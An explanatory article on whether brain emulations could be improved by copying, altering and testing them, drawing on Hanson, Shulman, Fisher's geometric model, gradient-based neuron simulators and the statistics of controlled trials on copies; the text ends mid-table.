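# Improving brain emulations by copying, changing and testing them

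## What it means to improve an emulation without understanding it

A whole brain emulation, also called an upload or em, is a computer program that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as the brain's owner would. Nobody has made one of a human being, and the existing models of much smaller brains are crude. People have written about the idea since the 1990s. Much of the interest comes from the fact that an emulated person would be a file, which its holder could copy, store and alter while knowing very little about how brains produce thought.

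One possible way to make emulations that think better than the people they came from is to try changes on copies, test the copies and keep whatever works. How far this search could get depends on what an emulation is and on why one might exist before we have a science of thought. So do the amount of computation it would use and whether anyone may run it on copies of a person.

### Porting a brain

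The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), compared emulation to porting, which means moving a program from one kind of machine to another. A programmer can port a program without knowing why it works or what it is for, but has to know what each instruction in its language does. If every instruction is translated correctly, the program runs as before, including the parts nobody understands.

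In a brain, the equivalent of an instruction is a small unit, such as a synapse (the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another), a cell or perhaps a cluster of cells. Hanson asked for a model of each kind of unit good enough to predict how its internal state changes as signals reach it. Someone would then have to take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. When a computer runs the unit models together, they should turn a given input into the same sort of output as the original brain would.

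Hanson expected good unit models to exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry work locally and with finite detail, and because brain states survive small disturbances. He granted that the models might be hard to find. He also cited a dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity may play an important role in the brain, but Hanson thought this extremely unlikely. If Penrose were right, local models of the units would not together reproduce the brain, and the comparison with porting would fail. Hanson also expected a model that got the hormonal regulation of emotion slightly wrong would probably go mad. Porting a brain therefore takes exact knowledge of the lowest level but almost none of the larger organisation.

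An emulation made this way would be opaque, meaning that people could run and alter it without knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Opacity comes in degrees. Neuroscientists have already identified a ring of neurons that the fruit fly uses as a compass, an example given in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), but nobody has identified the circuit that makes one mathematician better than another.

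A program might also imitate a person without being an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for models that produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

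The distinction matters for attempts at improvement because drugs work by acting on receptors and channels in nerve cells. If a program has nothing that corresponds to them, a drug-like change has nothing to act on, and medical knowledge of brains can't guide changes to the program. People could still change the diary model at random, but they wouldn't be changing a brain emulation.

### Copy, change, test, keep

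Stripped down, the search is a loop:

1. Record the emulation's complete condition at one moment. This record is a saved state, and the emulation can restart from it at any time.
2. Make copies from the saved state. Leave at least one alone, as a baseline copy, and change something in each of the others. The changed copies are variants.
3. Give all of them the same work and measure how well they do it. The result is each copy's score.
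4. Take the variant or variants with the best scores as the new starting point.
5. Go back to the beginning. One pass through the steps is a round.

Suppose experimenters suspect that a stronger response at one type of receptor would help an emulated engineer concentrate. They make 200 copies, scale the response by a different factor in each, and give every copy the same month of design problems. Most do worse than the baseline copy, and four do better. The experimenters would want to test those four again in case they were lucky, but they would not need to know why the change helped.

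The loop of copying, changing and testing requires a way to make changes and a way to recognise better work, but no theory of thought. People can often recognise better work without understanding how it was produced. For example, a reader can check that a proof is valid without knowing how its author's brain arrived at it. Computer scientists call procedures of this kind evolutionary algorithms, and animal breeders followed a version of the loop for thousands of years before genes were discovered.

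Experimenters would have several advantages over breeders and doctors, including the ability to compare a changed emulation with an unchanged baseline copy. In a medical trial, one group takes the drug and another does not. Researchers cannot observe the same patient with and without the drug at the same time, so they compare averages over many patients, and an average may not describe any one of them well. A baseline copy lets experimenters make that comparison for a single individual, because it starts the test with the same memories, training and mood. The two copies begin to diverge as soon as their experiences differ, so the match is closest at the start.

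Breeders are also handicapped because an outstanding animal passes on only half its genes, reshuffled, and nothing it learned. A copied emulation keeps everything, so each round of changes starts with all the gains from the last. As Hanson noted, the copy needs no raising or schooling before it can start work.

Saved states make any change to an emulation reversible, unlike brain surgery. If a variant turns out badly, the experimenters can restart from the state saved before the change, though the variant still exists until somebody stops it. They can also run as many trials at once as the hardware allows, whereas a breeder waits years for each generation.

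None of this makes helpful changes any more common. It makes the unhelpful ones cheap, at least for the experimenters.

### Selection, speed and redesign

There are other routes to able emulations, and it is easy to credit the search with what belongs to them.

One could simply choose the right people to emulate. Hanson expected investors to seek the few capable candidates with the most extreme and pliable values, and thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all labour niches. Choosing well could matter enormously to an economy, but it cannot produce a mind more capable than the most capable volunteer. The search for improvements would start with the emulations chosen this way.

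Running an emulation faster is different from making it think better. Hanson imagined uploads about 7 millimetres tall, living some 260 times faster than ordinary people. At that rate, an upload would experience a year in about 34 hours. It would finish its work sooner but make the same mistakes, so it would be no better a thinker per year lived. Speed would still help a search for improvements by shortening the wait for test results, which is a reason to want both speed and search.

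Redesign would start from knowledge of how the brain's larger organisation gives rise to thought, so that engineers could work out an improvement before making it. Hanson did not expect such knowledge early and placed it at the end of the upload era, when people might merge distinct copies or split off partial minds. In practice, redesign and search would overlap, because a hunch borrowed from pharmacology already involves some theory, and a long record of which changes helped could lead to more. The practical difference is that a searcher can keep a change just because it scores well, while a redesigner also has an explanation of why it should work.

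### Shulman's proposal

Hanson described something close to this loop in 1994. He remarked that values might evolve faster if someone crudely modified uploads, through torture or some equivalent of mind-altering drugs, and could restart each trial from exactly the same state. He did not advocate this and suspected that it would be unnecessary. He was concerned with what uploads would come to want, above all their willingness to work for low wages, and did not propose the method as a way to make them smarter.

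Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the fuller version of the argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Earlier that year, on 27 January, he gave a seminar in Oxford on the evolution of software minds (Oxford Martin School, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, 2010). His paper is mainly about groups of related emulations whose members would accept their own deletion for the sake of shared aims. Shulman called such a group a superorganism and thought better workers would be one of its advantages.

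Copying can increase an emulation's output without altering the emulation. People's output varies with fatigue, distraction and boredom, so an employer could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment of peak productivity, and start a fresh copy from that moment for each short job, deleting it afterwards. Shulman compared this benefit to a one-time multiplier on output, and put more weight on improvements that accumulate. Experimenters could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test the results, build the template for the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest.

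Shulman then carried the method over from teaching to the brain itself. Experimenters could alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expected most such alterations to leave the copy cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and some to make it more productive. That expectation is why deletion has such a large part in the proposal. If most variants fail, failed variants will soon occupy most of the hardware, and Shulman held that the ability to delete them and reuse the computation would be essential to make the exploration feasible. (Stopping a copy and storing its state would free the processors as well, at the price of storage.)

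Shulman also asked whether a change that improved one emulation would work on others. Some changes might exploit quirks of the person emulated, while others might carry over to unrelated emulations, much as a drug tested on one group of patients helps others. A change that carries over needs to be found only once, but if changes depend on personal quirks, every lineage would have to run its own search. The lineage that started first would then keep pulling ahead, which Shulman counted as a further advantage for superorganisms. He also warned that rivals under competitive pressure might adopt alterations that raised productivity but also raised the risk of insanity or of value drift, a change in what the emulation cares about.

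Shulman covered all this in a few paragraphs of a seven-page paper, which he described as a very brief sketch. He gave no estimate of what share of changes would help, how many rounds a useful gain would take or how much hardware the failures would use. He showed that the loop is conceivable if emulations exist, and that somebody would have a motive to run it.

The paper reached more readers through a post on the forum LessWrong, *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which reproduced the abstract and asked why Hanson, then writing regularly on the economics of uploads, had never responded to it. Hanson did respond, in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, which quoted the passage on copying, testing and deleting. Most of his objections concern superorganisms, but one also applies to the loop. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge afterwards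 into one mind that holds all their adaptations, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist. Choosing the best copy therefore requires specifying the task, and a search that kept only a single template would lose much of what its variants had learned. This seems right, though it is a stronger objection to having one template than to the loop. Hanson expected a labour market in which all the workers over some range of tasks are copies of one intensely trained emulation, which amounts to a template for each trade. He also argued that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains that Shulman credited to superorganisms, in which case an ordinary firm could run the search.

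### Brain emulation in late 2026

Scientists have completely mapped the wiring only of small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues, reviewing the field up to September 2025, counted about ten full wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and models of the worm that reproduce basic behaviours. Several teams had imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish finely enough to see synapses, but had not finished tracing them. The largest whole-brain connectome so far is that of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons, and tracing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Researchers have also mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and a piece of human brain of about the same size. The human piece is 0.00007% of the whole brain, and researchers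 had fully checked 104 of its neurons. A wiring diagram is only part of what an emulation needs. It gives the number of connections between two neurons but, as Mineault points out, not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells.

Working models lag behind the maps. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom and then eats. Its brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons. Although the company had announced an "uploaded" fly brain, its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that learning, plasticity and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Two weeks later a University of Washington team reported that it had trained a model of a worm's wiring to walk a fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* recounts.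 A walking virtual fly is therefore weak evidence that a model of a fly's brain is controlling it. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the company's model was not a full copy of a fly. In September, after the new male connectome had set off a wave of online demonstrations, Mineault still wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The lack of learning would by itself rule out the search that Shulman described, since nobody can teach such a model anything or test whether a change has made it learn better. A Stanford initiative announced in November 2026 aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, and scientists plan to spend five years collecting the data to train it. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether it is feasible or would be useful.

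## Choosing what to change

Experimenters with a saved state and room for a few hundred copies still have to choose what to change. They could alter an emulation's experience, a setting that applies to its whole brain, one type of receptor, an entire region or a single synapse. The neuroscientist Randal Koene (2011) argued that access to every operation underlying a mind would permit "gradual and tentative modifications" of its abilities, and even of what it finds rewarding, as long as it kept behaving in ways that keep it alive. But such access would allow far more changes than anyone could test, so the results depend heavily on which ones the experimenters try.

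### From saved states down to single synapses

The mildest option is to leave the emulated brain's workings alone and either copy the person at a different moment or train the copy differently. In *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expected them to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, or about 105,000 saved states for each year lived. The number of possible courses of training has no limit. Choosing among them takes some knowledge of teaching but none of brains, and the worst outcome is a badly taught person. Hanson also expected employers to want little variation in productivity among workers but a lot among trainees. This makes sense if employers copy only the best trainee, because a method that produces nine failures and one star is then better than one that produces ten decent workers. This approach can only produce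 people the original person could have become.

Experimenters can next change the brain-wide settings, which are numbers in the unit models that each apply to a huge number of units at once, such as how strongly a signal affects the receiving cell or how quickly synapses change with experience. There might be a few dozen of these, depending on the emulation. Trying four new values for each of ten settings, one change at a time, takes 40 variants. Trying every combination of the original and new values would take nearly ten million. Experimenters need to know only what each setting does inside its unit, which the emulation's builders already know.

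Changing a brain-wide setting can make an emulation fail abruptly. In *Jaxley*, a paper on software for simulating nerve cells, Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) multiplied the strength of all the recurrent synapses in a small network by a single factor. As they raised the factor, the network went from stable activity to regular firing and then to chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. If a whole brain behaves similarly, the useful range of some settings may be narrow.

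Experimenters could copy drug and gene effects that doctors and geneticists have already seen in people. There are probably thousands of candidates, and each requires some knowledge of where and how the drug or gene acts. In an emulation, experimenters could confine a drug's effect to one region or one class of cells, which a pill cannot do. Gene effects are harder to copy because a gene may improve someone's memory by steering the growth of the brain before birth and in childhood, and an adult emulation has finished growing. Experimenters would have to work out how the gene would have changed the adult brain and make those changes directly.

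They could also remove or add tissue. Anatomists divide the cortex into a few hundred areas, so removing one area at a time gives a few hundred variants and requires little more than a map. Hanson has suggested that human brains have a lot of spare capacity, and that an emulation could do its job without many of its modules. Removing them would save computation but would not necessarily improve the emulation's thinking.

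Adding tissue takes more knowledge, because experimenters have to decide where the new cells connect or trust the emulation to learn to use them. Evolution provides a precedent. Hanson remarked in 1994 that it built the brain largely by leaving old, complex systems alone and wrapping new modules around them. Similarly, *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014) describes how, after a gene duplicates, one copy can keep doing the old job while mutations alter the other. Experimenters might likewise duplicate a region, leave the original connected and alter only the duplicate.

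The most fine-grained option is to change individual connections at random, which requires no knowledge, only a random number generator. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* (de Vladar and Szathmáry, 2015) estimates that the human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, though other estimates are nearer 10¹⁴ synapses. Even with the lower figure, and only a choice between strengthening and weakening each connection, the number of combinations is 2 to the power of 10¹⁴. De Vladar and Szathmáry thought undirected variation in circuits was extremely unlikely to produce a better solution to a new problem. How unlikely depends on quantities defined in a much older model.

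### Fisher's geometric model

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher set out the model in about a page of a 1930 book. He wanted to show that evolution proceeds mainly by very small steps. Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each independent trait. One point in the space is the optimum, the best combination of traits, and the organism does worse the further it is from that point. A mutation moves the organism a fixed distance in a random direction. Fisher asked how often this brings it closer to the optimum.

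For an emulation, the traits are the independent ways in which its working could vary, and fitness is how well it does its job. Let z be its present distance from the optimum, s the size of a random change, and θ the angle between the change and the straight line to the optimum. By the law of cosines, the square of the new distance is

z² + s² − 2zs cos θ.

This is smaller than z² only if cos θ is greater than s/(2z). *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015) uses a probabilistic argument to reach the same condition, that the fraction of the change in the right direction must be greater than the size of the change divided by twice the distance to the optimum.

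In two or three dimensions, a random step has a fair chance of pointing roughly the right way. In thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the one you want. More exactly, cos θ follows something close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The probability that a random change helps is therefore about

1 − Φ(x), where x = s√n/(2z),

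and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The approximation is good for n above about 10.

A change helps 46% of the time when x is 0.1, 16% when x is 1, and 0.13%, or about one time in 740, when x is 3. The probability stays below one half but approaches it as the step shrinks, because a small patch of a large sphere's surface is nearly flat. Helpful changes can therefore be common, but in a space of many dimensions they have to be small.

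Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ connections, which all vary independently and matter equally. Then √n is 10⁷, and a change must be as small as one five-millionth of the distance to the optimum to have a 16% chance of helping.

Suppose the ideal brain for engineering differs from the present one by about 10% in the strength of each synapse, with some stronger and some weaker. The permitted step is then the same size as changing one synapse by 20% and leaving the others as they are. Even if that change helps, it improves only one synapse in a hundred trillion, and no test of engineering would detect the difference. If the experimenters instead change every synapse at random by 1%, x is 500,000 and the chance of an improvement is practically zero.

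One can also work out from the model how many trials a search would need. Suppose experimenters try one random change at a time, keep it if it helps and discard it if it doesn't. At the best step size, where x is about 0.6, each trial closes on average about 0.2/n of the remaining distance, counting the failures. Halving the distance takes about 3.4n trials:

| Independent directions (n) | Step with a 16% chance of helping, as a share of the distance to the optimum | Trials to halve the distance |
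|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | about 340 |
| 10,000 | 2% | about 34,000 |
| 1 million | 0.2% | about 3.4 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.00002% | about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |

These numbers are optimistic because they rest on the assumptions that a test can detect any improvement, however slight, and that the experimenters keep shrinking the steps as they get closer. Even with these assumptions, the project in the bottom row is hopeless, though a company might run the one in the top row.

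### How many directions matter

The key quantity is therefore n, the number of independent directions of change that affect performance. This reference calls n the effective dimension. It differs from the number of synapses because two connections that can only do the same job together count as one direction, and a connection whose changes don't affect performance isn't counted.

Tenaillon gives a formula for the in-between cases, where some directions matter more than others:

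effective dimension = n/(1 + CV²).

CV is the coefficient of variation of the directions' importance, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A direction's importance here combines how much performance depends on it and how far a typical change moves along it. If all directions are equally important, CV is zero and the effective dimension is n. If 10 directions out of 1,000 matter and the other 990 each matter a thousandth as much, the effective dimension is about 12. That's encouraging, but many weak directions can add up. With 100 strong directions and 10¹⁴ others, each a ten-billionth as important, the effective dimension is about a million.

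Nobody has estimated this kind of complexity for a brain. Estimates for whole organisms are surprisingly low: Tenaillon reports 0.5 for bacteria, 1 for yeast, 3 for the worm *C. elegans*, 26 for the gut bacterium *E. coli* by another method and 40 for a virus. A virus is presumably less complex than a worm, so the methods can't all be measuring the same thing. Tenaillon suggests that the lowest figures may reflect how many traits a single mutation affects, and that models of long-term adaptation should probably use a higher number.

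A more relevant hint comes from artificial neural networks that Hervé Le Nagard and colleagues evolved in a computer. The effective dimension of these networks depended more on the difficulty of the task than on the size of the network. If that held for brains, their 10¹⁴ synapses would be less of an obstacle than they seem. However, the tasks were fitting simple and complicated polynomials, which is much easier than a month of engineering design.

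Evidence from simulated nerve cells is mixed. Deistler and colleagues fitted a model of one cell with 1,390 adjustable parameters to a synthetic recording of its voltage. They found many sets of values that matched the recording, with some parameters tightly constrained and others hardly at all, which is the pattern expected when the effective dimension is low. They also trained a network of such cells to recognise handwritten digits. Training barely altered the overall range of the parameter values, yet accuracy fell, sometimes to chance, when the researchers reset some groups of parameters to their starting values. Parameters that look interchangeable in the statistics may therefore still matter a lot as a group.

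Experimenters can partly choose the dimension, n, of their search. If they vary only ten brain-wide settings, n is at most ten, so they can take large steps and will learn something from a few dozen trials. But they can find only the brains that those ten settings can produce, and the best of these might be only slightly better than the original. Changing single connections could in principle produce almost any brain, but that leaves so many possibilities that a blind search makes no useful progress.

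Settings that govern learning may offer a way around this trade-off. A learning rate is one number, but changing it affects how experience alters every synapse. The brain then makes the fine adjustments itself, and not at random. De Vladar and Szathmáry modelled a population of small circuits in which successful circuits overwrite poor ones while connections strengthen between neurons that fire together. The learned connections came to reflect which changes improved performance, so new variations tended to be helpful. When the model was rerun with those connections in place, it reached the solution orders of magnitude faster. This result is theoretical, and they left open how a real brain would copy one circuit onto another. But even with ordinary learning alone, a small improvement in how an emulation learns could be worth more than any number of direct edits to its synapses.

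### Where a brain may depart from the model

In Fisher's model, there is one optimum, performance falls off equally in every direction from it, and each random change moves all the traits at once. Any of these assumptions might be false for a brain.

The landscape may have many peaks. Two excellent mathematicians can think quite differently, and a mixture of their habits might be worse than either. A search can then get stuck at a point where every small change does harm, even though something much better exists further away. De Vladar and Szathmáry saw this happen in their model when they wired the circuits sparsely and at random. Tenaillon points out that microbes in most long experiments converge on similar fitness, which would be odd if there were many peaks of different heights. But microbes in a flask have a simpler task than engineers, so I wouldn't give this much weight.

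Each change may also affect fewer traits than Fisher supposed. Large studies that disable or suppress genes suggest that only a few mutations affect many traits, although biologists still argue about how to count traits. If brains work this way, experimenters could improve one ability without changing the others, and each separate search would have fewer dimensions.

The starting distance matters as much as the dimension, because x falls as z rises. Something far from its optimum is easy to improve. In experiments with viruses that infect bacteria, up to 20% of mutations helped the least fit strains, and researchers detected no helpful ones in the fittest. If human ability is near its ceiling, improvements would be harder to find in a search that starts from the most able people.

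The human brain may not be close to the best design for work such as software engineering, because natural selection did not favor brains for that work and was limited by energy supply and skull size. De Vladar and Szathmáry list the energy that synapses use and the shortage of space for wiring among the constraints on real brains. An emulation would need more computation to run extra synapses but would not have to fit them into a skull. The biggest gains might therefore come from changes that these constraints ruled out in biological brains, which is a reason to study adding tissue more closely than rearranging it.

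Helpful changes also interfere with one another. Suppose a type of signal is 10% too weak, and two separate changes each strengthen it by 10%. Either change alone is an improvement, but together they make the signal too strong. Tenaillon cites an example in bacteria, where several mutations reduced the activity of an added gene that burdened the cells. Each mutation helped on its own, but in combination they reduced the activity too far. Experimenters with a list of twenty successful changes would still have to test the combinations.

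### The dispute over fragility

Hanson assumes in *The Age of Em* that brains will remain too poorly understood for people to reorganise emulations usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks, though his wage forecast supposes a time when 1,000 useful tweaks exist.

In a mailing list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) explained why reorganising a brain would be so hard. He asked his readers to imagine dozens of financial programs from decades ago, all badly tangled and available only as object code, the machine instructions a compiler produces from what the programmer wrote. Working out a generic financial program from these would be very hard. He thought it would be just as hard to extract a generic brain from examples of human brains, or to make an old, inflexible emulation young again. The comparison also applies to random changes, though he was not discussing them,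 because altering instructions at random in such a program will usually break it.

Hanson's correspondent, Rafal Smigrodzki, replied that brains are modular and organise themselves from a few principles, so one would need to understand only those principles. He cited brain–machine interfaces, which can bypass large parts of the brain's own processing with a few hundred electrodes and still move a limb. Hanson answered that one example did not show that brains are more modular than most software, and that nobody knew how many implementation details the principles would need to work.

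I think Hanson was right that the modularity of the brain is an open question. But object code is a misleading guide to how random damage affects a brain. One wrong instruction can stop a program, whereas people lose neurons all the time without noticing. Hanson's own case for emulation relied on brain states surviving small disturbances. Any emulation would contain many small measurement errors, so it would work only if brains could tolerate them.

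In an online discussion of the book, Alex Mennen recalled Hanson's argument as having two parts: random changes break brains, and we don't know enough to choose good changes deliberately. Mennen answered the first part by noting that many people with damaged or malformed brains function well, even some who have lost a whole hemisphere. Electrical stimulation can also already improve performance in narrow domains. Mennen concluded that evolutionary algorithms were fairly likely to produce significant improvements, and reported that Hanson, in conversation, had not seemed very confident that they wouldn't.

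In Fisher's model, tolerating damage does not make improvements easier to find. Biologists often write fitness as e raised to the power −αz², where z is the distance from the optimum and α sets how steeply fitness falls with that distance. A robust organism has a low α, so harmful and helpful changes both affect its fitness less. The probability that a change helps depends only on s, n and z, not on α. If brains are robust in this sense, most variants will survive and be nearly indistinguishable from the baseline copy.

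The medical cases fit this reading. Surgeons remove or disconnect a hemisphere mostly in children with severe epilepsy, and the operation usually leaves them with half their field of vision and weakness on one side. Many go on to talk, walk and attend school, which is a remarkable recovery but not an improvement on normal ability. The stimulation studies are better evidence for Mennen, because in them a crude change made something work better. They don't show how many such changes exist or how much a gain on one task worsens performance on others.

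Tolerance still helps, because it allows experimenters to make larger changes without destroying the variant. It also suggests that many directions of change hardly matter, which might mean a low effective dimension. So Mennen has a good answer to the claim that nearly every change would wreck an emulation, but not to the claim that useful changes are few. I suspect that coarse changes would yield some gains fairly quickly and that few useful changes would then remain, which is close to Hanson's limited set of tweaks.

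### Computing which way is up

Experimenters might be able to calculate which direction to change an emulation's parameters in, rather than choosing by hunch or at random, as assumed so far. Any score that varies smoothly with the parameters has a gradient, which lists how much the score would rise or fall for a tiny increase in each parameter. A small change to all the parameters in proportion to the gradient improves the score more than any other change of the same size.

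In Fisher's model, the gradient points straight at the optimum, so any step along it shorter than twice the distance to the optimum helps, whatever the number of dimensions. With 10¹⁴ dimensions, a random step typically moves only about a ten-millionth of its length toward the optimum.

A simple way to find a gradient is to change one parameter slightly, run the simulation to see how the score changes, and repeat for every parameter. Backpropagation, the method engineers use to train artificial neural networks, takes far less computation because it doesn't need a separate run for each parameter. A computer runs the simulation once, then works backwards through its steps, using the chain rule of calculus to find how each parameter contributed to the result.

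The computer needs the equations for each unit, which an emulation has by definition, but it doesn't need a theory of thought. The equations must be differentiable, meaning that small changes in their inputs produce small, calculable changes in their outputs. Traditional brain simulators could not do these calculations. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) introduced BrainPy, a simulator that could, and demonstrated it on models of spiking neurons.

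Jaxley, the software that Deistler and colleagues published in 2025, computes gradients for much more detailed cells, with branching shapes and several kinds of ion channel. In their largest speed test, they simulated 2,000 such neurons and a million synapses for 200 milliseconds, which took 21 seconds on one graphics processor. Computing the gradient for all 3.2 million parameters took 144 seconds. Estimating it by changing the parameters one at a time would have taken more than two years.

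For the cell with 1,390 parameters, following the gradient gave a good match within 100 iterations, while a genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary algorithm, still had an error about a hundred times larger after 500 iterations. The gradient's advantage depended on the number of parameters, as one would expect from Fisher's model. When the researchers fitted real recordings with 25 adjustable parameters, a parallel genetic algorithm did about as well.

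They then trained networks to perform tasks. One with 20 recurrent neurons learned to judge whether a noisy signal was positive or negative on average, and was right 99.9% of the time. The digit-reading network had about 106,000 parameters and reached 94.2% accuracy on images it had not seen, better than a simple linear classifier but slightly worse than an ordinary artificial network of similar size. These tasks are modest, but the result matters for emulation because the method tuned a hundred thousand biological parameters at once, without anybody knowing their values beforehand.

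The main difficulty in extending these results to a person is the length of time that must be simulated. The digit-reading network ran for 10 milliseconds of simulated time, and the signal-judging task took half a second, or 20,000 simulation steps. Deistler and colleagues fit recordings up to one second long and describe longer ones as challenging. A month of engineering work is 2.6 million seconds, or about 10¹¹ steps of the same size.

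Memory is part of the problem. Working backwards requires the state of the simulation at every step, which can take terabytes for large networks. Jaxley saves only some of the states and recomputes the rest, which uses less memory but takes more time. Including that extra work, a gradient takes between 3 and 20 times as much computation as running the simulation. This would be worthwhile if the gradient were useful, but it isn't.

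Over a long test, the gradient probably wouldn't be useful. If a small disturbance in a brain doubled every tenth of a second, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ in ten seconds. The gradient would then be extremely large, and would correctly describe only the effects of changes too small to make. In other systems, the influence of early events fades and the gradient shrinks towards zero. Deistler and colleagues had this kind of problem with a model of the retina, and dealt with it by cutting off the calculation every 50 milliseconds. This works when causes and effects are close together in time. But if an engineer makes a bad assumption on Monday and discovers it on Thursday, a calculation that covers only 50 milliseconds can't connect the two.

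Some scores also don't work with gradients. The number of times a neuron fires was unsuitable for Jaxley because it jumps from one whole number to the next, so the researchers used averages and standard deviations of voltage instead. A client's decision to accept a design is yes-or-no, and it depends on people and tools outside the simulation, which gradients can't pass through. Reinforcement learning methods can estimate a direction of change from rewards alone, but the estimates are noisy and may need many runs.

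Gradients look most useful for short tests, such as holding a list in mind for a second or noticing a faint signal. Experimenters could use them to find promising changes among millions of parameters and then make variants with those changes. They would still have to give the variants engineering work to find out whether one that holds a list slightly better is also a better engineer.

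## Testing a changed copy

Experimenters can use a gradient, or a hunch from pharmacology, to choose which changes to try on copies. Short tests give the cleanest comparisons, because a changed copy and its baseline are most alike at the start. But many of the qualities an employer wants take months or years to show.

### Copies as controls

In the example of the emulated engineer, the change might strengthen one type of receptor by 5%. The experimenters pick a saved state from a morning when the engineer was rested and had nothing urgent to do. They use it to make a set of baseline copies and a set of variants with this one change. The copies all wake in identical virtual offices and get the same briefing, the same software and the same design problems in the same order. No copy should know which set it belongs to, because that knowledge could affect its work, just as people may work differently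 if they believe they have taken a stimulant. The people who grade the designs shouldn't know which set each design came from either.

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay about people who live as software, Karnofsky thought that social science may progress so slowly mainly because it lacks comparisons as clean as this. His example is meditation, where even a large randomised trial usually gives an ambiguous result. A digital person could have a copy meditate for several years, see how the copy turned out, and then decide whether to meditate too.

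Karnofsky also expected bolder experiments. Few New Yorkers would let a coin toss decide whether they move to Chicago, but some might accept payment for having a copy move there, especially if a copy that regretted the move could choose to be replaced by a New York copy. A few people could run such experiments and everyone else could learn from them. With changes to the brain, how much others learn depends on whether a change that works on one person works on the next, a question Shulman raised.

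The copies must also make an effort during the test. Karnofsky suggested that they might do so because they share the experimenter's goal, expect a pleasant retirement as payment, or regard the original and its copies as one person. The original can also predict a copy's attitude by examining its own, because the two begin with the same state of mind. This argument is sound for baseline copies but weaker for variants, because a change to the brain may alter how willing the copy is to work on design problems for a month. The experimenters may then mistake boredom for a lack of engineering ability.

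### What still differs

Comparing a changed emulation with the baseline takes more than one copy of each, because brains are noisy. A synapse often fails to release its chemical signal when an impulse arrives, and an emulation that includes such failures has to draw random numbers to decide when they happen. If baseline copies draw the same numbers and receive exactly the same inputs, they will have identical thoughts throughout the month, so running a hundred of them would give the same result as running one.

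Giving a variant the same random numbers as a baseline copy helps only briefly. The change alters the timing of some signals, and if small disturbances grow quickly, the two brains will soon be in different states. After that, they differ by chance as well as because of their receptors. For example, one copy may happen to think of a simpler design that the other never finds. Clients and colleagues add more variation because they react to what each copy does.

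The experimenters therefore need several copies of each variant, all with different random numbers. A standard rule of thumb is to use about 16σ²/δ² copies of each variant, where σ is the standard deviation of results among copies of the same variant and δ is the difference the experimenters want to detect. This gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

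Suppose engineers' monthly results have a standard deviation of 20 points between people and 5 points from month to month for the same person. To detect a gain of 2 points, a trial on different people would need about 1,700 in each group, while a trial on copies of one person would need about 100. If the trial lasts a month, each group of copies still does over eight copy-years of work (a copy-year is one subjective year lived by one copy). Detecting a 1-point gain would take four times as many copies. If the experimenters test many variants and keep the best, they must also allow for the luck in the winner's score.

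Testing a change on a hundred copies from one saved state gives precise results, but only about one person on one morning. A change that helps a tired engineer might do nothing for a rested one. It would be wiser to start some copies from a good morning, some from a bad afternoon, and some from other people, even though the results would vary more.

### Short tests and long ones

Experimenters can run the quickest tests in minutes, measuring how fast a copy presses a button when a light comes on or how many digits it can repeat. A set of reasoning puzzles can be done in an hour. Testing whether a copy can learn a new branch of engineering might take a year, and testing whether it can do original research might take five. Experimenters can find out whether a variant stays sane and keeps its friends only by watching it over time.

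If short tests predicted long-run performance well, the experimenters could mostly do without the long ones. They need to know a score's reliability, the correlation r between a variant's score and its true merit. Industrial psychologists have measured something similar in job applicants and employees for a century. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, give average correlations between common hiring tests and later or current job performance. Most of these correlations are lower than the figures the field had relied on since 1998, because earlier researchers had often overcorrected for employees varying less than applicants do. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports a still lower correlation for general ability tests, based on 153 samples from this century with 40,740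 people.

The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that the higher scorer of two people is also the better worker, assuming that scores and performance both follow normal distributions.

| Test | Correlation with job performance | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
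| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| General ability test (Sackett and colleagues) | 0.31 | 60% |
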